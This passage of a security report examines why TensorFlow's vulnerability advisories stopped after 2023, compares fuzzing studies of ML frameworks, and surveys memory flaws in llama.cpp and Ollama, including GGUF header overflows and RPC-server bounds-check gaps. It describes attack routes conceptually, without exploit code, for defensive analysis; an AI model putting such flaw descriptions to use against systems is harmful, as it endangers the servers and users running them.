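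The extra layer slows each request to the operating system. The slowdown is probably small while a model multiplies matrices, which needs few such requests, and larger while it loads data from disk. A sandbox is harder to design for a model that needs a GPU, because the process must have access to the GPU's driver, and a hijacked process could attack the driver.

In Chrome, CVE-2026-8509 let an attacker run arbitrary code, but the flaw alone didn't let that code out of the sandbox. Averlon's *CVE-2026-11063* describes another Chrome flaw, a failure on Windows to validate untrusted input to WebNN properly. Chromium's *WebNN* explains that the WebNN service runs in the GPU process, apart from the process that displays the web page. An attacker who had already taken over the page's process could potentially have used this second flaw to escape the sandbox.

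gVisor's developers warn about the same kind of route, since a sandboxed program may be able to reach a vulnerable service outside. "A sandbox is not a substitute for a secure architecture," they write. For a TensorFlow model, the program that collects the results is one such route. Chromium advises developers either to restrict a model's output to simple types, such as a list of numbers, or to process it in another sandbox.

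## Did the flaws run out after 2023?

The flaws did not run out, although fewer may be left. In February 2026, *GPU-Fuzz* reported an out-of-bounds read in TensorFlow 2.20.0, in Conv2D, an operation that most image models use, and the developers confirmed it. Yet the project's list of numbered advisories ends with the batch for version 2.12.0, in March 2023.

Developers may have fixed most of the flaws, researchers may have turned to other software, or the project may have stopped announcing such flaws as vulnerabilities. More than one of these could be true. If the project did stop announcing them, that could have led researchers to move on, since people have less reason to look for crashes if they can't get CVEs for them.

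### What the dates show

If the advisories stopped because the flaws had been fixed, the batches should have shrunk gradually, and good fuzzers should find little in newer versions. The last three batches did shrink, from 59 advisories to 27 and then 20. But earlier batches had also shrunk and then grown again, partly because different groups were reporting flaws. A drop from 20 to zero also seems too sudden for fixes alone to explain. Batches had come every two to four months since May 2021, and at that pace about four more would have appeared by May 2024.

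If numbered advisories stopped because the project changed what it counts as a vulnerability, its policy should have changed at about the time they stopped. The dates are compatible with this but don't settle it. The maintainers probably adopted the present rules between March 2023 and May 2024. A change early in that period would explain the whole gap in advisories, but a late one would leave about a year in which the old rules applied and no numbered advisory appeared.

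The old practice seems to have lasted a little longer than the list, because the crash in `upper_bound` has a 2023 CVE number even though its fix came after the last batch. But the CVE entry appeared more than a year after the fix, and GitLab lists the flaw directly above the 2.12.0 batch. Publication may therefore have stalled before the rules changed, perhaps for lack of staff.

Few reports could mean that researchers lost interest or that repairs left fewer flaws to find. Testing newer versions is the best way to tell which, because flaws would still be easy to find if researchers had only lost interest. Four fuzzing studies came out in 2023 or later, but only two tested a version newer than 2.12.0.

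| Tool | TensorFlow version | Result | Developers' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConFL | mainly 2.8 | 84 flaws across several TensorFlow versions | all 84 have CVEs |
| TensorScope | 2.11 | 257 bugs in six frameworks, including 26 crashes in TensorFlow | recognised all 257 |
| Orion | 2.13.0 | 135 flaws in TensorFlow and PyTorch together | confirmed 76 |
| GPU-Fuzz | 2.20.0 | 13 bugs in three frameworks, two of them in TensorFlow | confirmed both TensorFlow bugs |

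### ConFL and TensorScope looked at older versions

The ConFL paper dates from 2023, but the flaws it reports belong to the earlier wave. The examples that Liu and colleagues give have CVE numbers from 2020 to 2022. They count three of the 84 flaws as critical and 13 as high in severity.

*Differential Testing of Cross Deep Learning Framework APIs* (Deng, Meng and colleagues, 2023) describes TensorScope, the tool that compares equivalent functions in six frameworks. TensorScope finds these functions through converters, which translate models from one framework's format to another's and contain rules about which functions do the same job. It then works out which arguments each function accepts and gives the equivalent functions the same input.

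In 72 hours of testing, the researchers found 177 crashes and 80 wrong or inconsistent results. In one of those 80, a converter changed the number type of certain operations, which reduced the accuracy of the image classifier MobileNet from 72.3% to 68.8% and made it label a picture of a snail as a "bubble". Such a bug can harm users, but it doesn't let an attacker read or change memory.

The 26 TensorFlow crashes were 13 segmentation faults and 13 aborts. TensorScope also led to five TensorFlow CVEs, including those for SobolSample, TensorListConcat and FractionalMaxPoolGrad. All five have 2022 numbers, and version 2.11.0 already contained the fixes, so the researchers probably started on older versions. TensorScope's results, like ConFL's, therefore provide little evidence about what happened after the advisories stopped.

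### Orion found flaws in version 2.13.0

Orion, the fuzzer in *Security Knowledge-Guided Fuzzing of Deep Learning Libraries*, looks for new flaws using rules drawn from past ones. In one version of the paper, 278 of those 376 past flaws come from TensorFlow's own advisories.

For example, according to an old advisory, SparseTensorDenseAdd, which adds a sparse tensor to an ordinary one, didn't check whether the dimensions of its arguments agreed. The researchers turned this into a rule that gives a function two tensors with conflicting dimensions. When Orion applied the rule to `lower_bound`, which finds where a value belongs in a sorted row and requires two tensors of rank 2, the process crashed with a segmentation fault. Its counterpart, `upper_bound`, is the function in the late CVE entry, so this may be another case in which developers repaired one function but left a similar one vulnerable.

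When the paper came out, developers had confirmed 76 of Orion's 135 reports and had not yet answered the other 59. Of the confirmed reports, 69 described previously unknown flaws, and the developers had already fixed the flaws in the other seven.

The totals combine TensorFlow with PyTorch, and the researchers use "vulnerability" broadly. When they collected past PyTorch problems, they searched for wrong results and slow performance as well as memory errors. The 76 is therefore not a count of memory flaws in TensorFlow. But the paper reports that Orion found 31.8% more flaws in TensorFlow than DeepRel, an older fuzzer, so both tools found some there.

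No numbered advisory followed. It seems unlikely that all the confirmed flaws were in PyTorch, so TensorFlow's developers were probably confirming flaws without adding them to the list. This is the best evidence that the list ended because the project changed what it announced. It is also evidence against the idea that repairs had already removed nearly every flaw a fuzzer could find.

Language models were already writing tests for these libraries at the time. The tool TitanFuzz had a model generate programs that call TensorFlow or PyTorch functions, and its successor AtlasFuzz guided the model towards unusual programs. Orion found 13.63% more flaws than AtlasFuzz in TensorFlow and 18.42% more in PyTorch. Language models have improved greatly since then, so the comparison is a poor guide to what an AI system would find today.

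### GPU-Fuzz and version 2.20.0

GPU-Fuzz tests for memory errors in code that runs on GPUs, which AddressSanitizer can't examine. It runs each test under Nvidia's compute-sanitizer, which detects invalid memory accesses on a GPU even if the program doesn't crash.

The tool chooses arguments that obey an operation's documented rules. Its researchers spent about a month extracting 45 such rules for 13 operators. For a convolution, one of them relates the height of the output to the height of the input:

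output height = (input height + 2P − D(K − 1) − 1) / S + 1

P is the padding added at each edge, K is the filter's size, D is the spacing between the points the filter reads, and S is how far the filter moves at each step. With an input height of 128, P = 1, K = 5, D = 1 and S = 1, the output height is (128 + 2 − 4 − 1) / 1 + 1 = 126.

A program called a constraint solver finds numbers that satisfy the rules. By default, it tends to return similar solutions, often at the limit of what a rule allows. So GPU-Fuzz picks one setting at a time and forbids the values it has already tried, which pushes the solver towards new combinations.

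| Framework | Memory errors | Other failures |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch 2.3.1 | 6 | 1 |
| TensorFlow 2.20.0 | 1 | 1 |
| PaddlePaddle 2.6.1 | 0 | 4 |

Five of the PyTorch errors corrupted or misread memory without any visible failure. Developers had confirmed 11 of the 13 bugs and fixed another. The remaining bug, a misaligned write in a PyTorch function for sparse matrices, had only been reported.

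Both TensorFlow bugs were in Conv2D. The first was an indexing error that made the GPU kernel read outside its memory, which could cause a crash later. The second was an integer overflow while TensorFlow was calculating how to divide the work among GPU threads, and a failed assertion stopped TensorFlow before the GPU started. The arguments that trigger these bugs meet the documented rules for a convolution, so shape inference would probably accept them in a stored graph too.

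The researchers also compared GPU-Fuzz with NNSmith, which generates whole models, in five four-hour runs of each tool on PyTorch. NNSmith averaged 296 bugs per run, most of them numerical mismatches. GPU-Fuzz averaged 106, of which 26 were memory errors and 80 were faulty configurations. These averages probably count failing tests, since the whole study found only 13 distinct bugs. A raw bug total is a bad measure of memory safety because it includes other kinds of bugs.

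GPU-Fuzz found only one new memory error in TensorFlow, which is consistent with years of repairs having helped. But it covers 13 operators, while TensorFlow has well over a thousand, and it doesn't test CPU kernels, where AddressSanitizer works and which earlier fuzzers tested most heavily. Running IvySyn or ConFL on a current release with the original settings and counting the crashes would test the repairs better.

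### New numbers for old flaws

Many of the TensorFlow flaws that turn up in a search for 2026 are years old. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3208* (2026), a typical entry, appeared on 13 July 2026 and describes a crash when TensorFlow converts certain NumPy arrays. The project had already assigned this flaw an identifier in 2022 and fixed it in version 2.11.0.

PYSEC numbers identify entries in the Python Packaging Authority's database of flaws in Python packages. The year in the number is when the entry was added, which can be long after the flaw became public.

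| New number | Flaw | Original number | Release with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| PYSEC-2026-3208 | crash when converting NumPy arrays | TFSA-2022-146 | 2.11.0, November 2022 |
| PYSEC-2026-3121 | out-of-bounds read for ReverseSequence | TFSA-2022-002 | 2.8.0, February 2022 |
| PYSEC-2026-957 | crash in TensorListConcat | CVE-2022-41891 | 2.11.0, November 2022 |

The AI Vulnerability Database has similarly given AVID-2026 numbers to old TensorFlow flaws. Anyone who counts identifiers by year would count many flaws twice and conclude that a second wave began in 2026. Sorting flaws by the release that fixed them avoids this, because that release stays the same no matter how many databases copy the entry.

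The new entries can help a company that still runs TensorFlow 2.10.0. That version has the NumPy flaw, and a scanner that uses PYSEC numbers should report it.

### Other frameworks have the flaws without the advisories

Similar flaws exist in other machine-learning frameworks. IvySyn found dangerous crashes in a similar share of PyTorch's kernels. An early attempt to extend ConFL found three out-of-bounds accesses in PyTorch and four flaws in PaddlePaddle, including a double free. TensorScope found 28 crashes in PyTorch, 23 in PaddlePaddle and 100 in MindSpore.

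TensorFlow's long list of advisories is unusual. When Orion collected past flaws, it found 407 reports on TensorFlow's advisory page but only four published vulnerabilities for PyTorch, so it had to search PyTorch's ordinary bug reports instead. Keywords turned up 1,739 candidates, and a manual review left 98.

TensorScope shows the same difference with a single tool. It led to eight CVEs. The five for TensorFlow all concern crashes or bad memory accesses, while the other three are for code injection in PyTorch and PaddlePaddle. None of the eight covers any of the 151 crashes in PyTorch, PaddlePaddle and MindSpore.

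TensorFlow's totals for 2021 and 2022 were therefore high partly because the project counted crashes. If it later adopted a stricter definition, its list could resemble PyTorch's even if the quality of the code hadn't changed.

### Model files and llama.cpp

Security researchers have meanwhile found many memory flaws in llama.cpp, a C and C++ program that runs large language models on a user's own computer. Other popular tools, including Ollama and LM Studio, build on it. *Breaking Local AI Runtimes* (Tokarev and Itach, 2026) explains that companies run models locally when their data is too sensitive to send to an outside service. The growing use of such software probably drew some researchers away from TensorFlow, although none of this shows that the people who had reported TensorFlow's flaws switched to it.

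llama.cpp reads models in a format called GGUF, which differs from a SavedModel in an important way. A GGUF file contains trained values and a header that describes them, but llama.cpp supplies the calculation itself. An attacker who writes the file can choose the shapes and types of tensors but can't choose an arbitrary sequence of operations. Most of the flaws that such a file can reach are therefore in the code that reads the header and sizes the buffers.

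The first reports came in January 2024. In *GGML GGUF File Format Vulnerabilities*, Willison quotes the researcher Neil Archibald, who found that the GGML library didn't validate input files properly and that several of the resulting memory errors were potentially exploitable. The developers had patches ready six days after hearing about the errors.

More flaws followed in the same code. OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) describes an integer overflow in the function that loads a GGUF file, which could cause reads and writes outside a heap buffer. The repair was incomplete. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026) describes another overflow in the same function that still made the buffer too small, so the program wrote at least 528 bytes of the attacker's data past its end.

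Vulners' *CVE-2026-33298* describes the closest match to TensorFlow's shape flaws. Certain dimensions in the file could make the function that calculates a tensor's size in bytes overflow and return a number that was much too small. A later check that the tensor fits into its buffer can then succeed, and code that uses the real dimensions runs past the end of the buffer.

In May 2026, oss-security's *Security Advisory* (2026) reported further flaws in the GGUF readers, including a missing upper limit on the value that sets data alignment in the file. A researcher posted these reports to a mailing list, and the message doesn't show that the developers confirmed them.

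Ollama has also had memory errors that start from a model file. *Bleeding Llama* describes a 2026 flaw that let an attacker without an account read memory outside a heap buffer, and estimates that roughly 300,000 servers on the internet were potentially vulnerable. In *Lethal Language Models*, Gerste used a different flaw in the handling of GGUF files to run arbitrary code on a vulnerable Ollama installation.

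### The empty tensor of November 2026

On 26 November 2026 the security company VulnCheck disclosed a flaw in llama.cpp that closely resembles TensorFlow's problems with empty tensors. It affects the RPC server, an optional component that lets several machines share the running of one model. A client can ask this server to copy one tensor into another. *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the server skipped its bounds check if the destination tensor had no elements. The copy could then write to memory outside the buffer.

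ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) rates the flaw 9.3 and says an attacker could crash the server or run code on it. Build b12658 contains the fix. Nobody had reported a real attack by late November.

An attacker has to reach llama.cpp's RPC server over a network to trigger this flaw, and can't do it with a model file. Most llama.cpp users never start that server. Its documentation calls it "fragile and insecure" and warns against using it on an open network, much as TensorFlow's policy warns about `tf.train.Server`.

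The RPC server is nevertheless the part of llama.cpp most like TensorFlow, because a client can send it a computation as well as data. Two earlier flaws were in the code that rebuilds tensors from a client's message:

- In Vulners' *CVE-2026-34159 llama.cpp*, the server did no bounds checks at all if one field of a tensor's description was zero. An attacker could read and write any memory in the process.
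- The repair rejected that one case. Intruder's *CVE-2026-78147* (2026) reports that the server still didn't validate the type of operation or its parameters. The project's bug tracker closed the report automatically because nobody had responded.

This closely resembles TensorFlow. In both, someone outside the program chooses an operation and its arguments, the native code omits a check, and the first fix covers only the reported case.

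### The ten flaws from DEF CON

In August 2026, Tokarev and Itach presented ten llama.cpp flaws at the DEF CON security conference. Attackers can reach seven of them through the following routes, none of which requires a malicious model file.

- Three need web requests to llama-server, llama.cpp's HTTP server. MITRE's *llama.cpp b3978–b9058 Integer Underflow via DRY Sampler* (2026) covers an out-of-bounds read in code that discourages repetitive text. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43631* and Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-43632* (2026) cover two uses after free.
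- Two need a crafted file of saved working data, which is separate from the model. The attacker must be able to write to the folder where the server keeps such files. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-43629* (2026) describes an out-of-bounds write, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43630* describes a read that can reveal memory addresses.
- Two depend on how another program calls the library. One is an integer overflow in a function that reserves memory for a batch of text, in NVD's *CVE-2026-43627*. The other, in Debian's *CVE-2026-43622*, is a double free in sample code for Android apps.

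The remaining three are CVE-2026-43623, CVE-2026-43624 and CVE-2026-43626. A model file may be able to reach at least one of them, since Tokarev and Itach also audited the code that reads GGUF headers and mention a malicious model in a mobile app as one attack route.

The two use-after-free flaws come from timing and have little to do with shapes. llama-server has an option that unloads an idle model to save memory. A request can arrive just before the unloading and pass the check that the model is loaded. If the server unloads the model while the request's thread is still reading a long message, the thread then uses a vocabulary that has already been freed. Tokarev and Itach found these flaws by reading the code and imagining two threads running at once. A fuzzer that calls one kernel at a time would miss them.

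They used a similar flaw to run code of their choice inside an Android app, but didn't manage to do so on the server. Together, the ten are good evidence that native code in AI software is fragile, but weaker evidence that TensorFlow's particular mistakes are common elsewhere. The GGUF and RPC flaws are better evidence that those mistakes are common.

The ten flaws also nearly went uncounted because they lacked CVE numbers. Tokarev and Itach began reporting flaws to the project in July 2025, and the maintainers closed several reports without a fix. The pair asked MITRE for CVE numbers, but it hadn't assigned any after months of requests. VulnCheck reserved the numbers in May 2026, and on 1 June five of the ten flaws were still not fixed.
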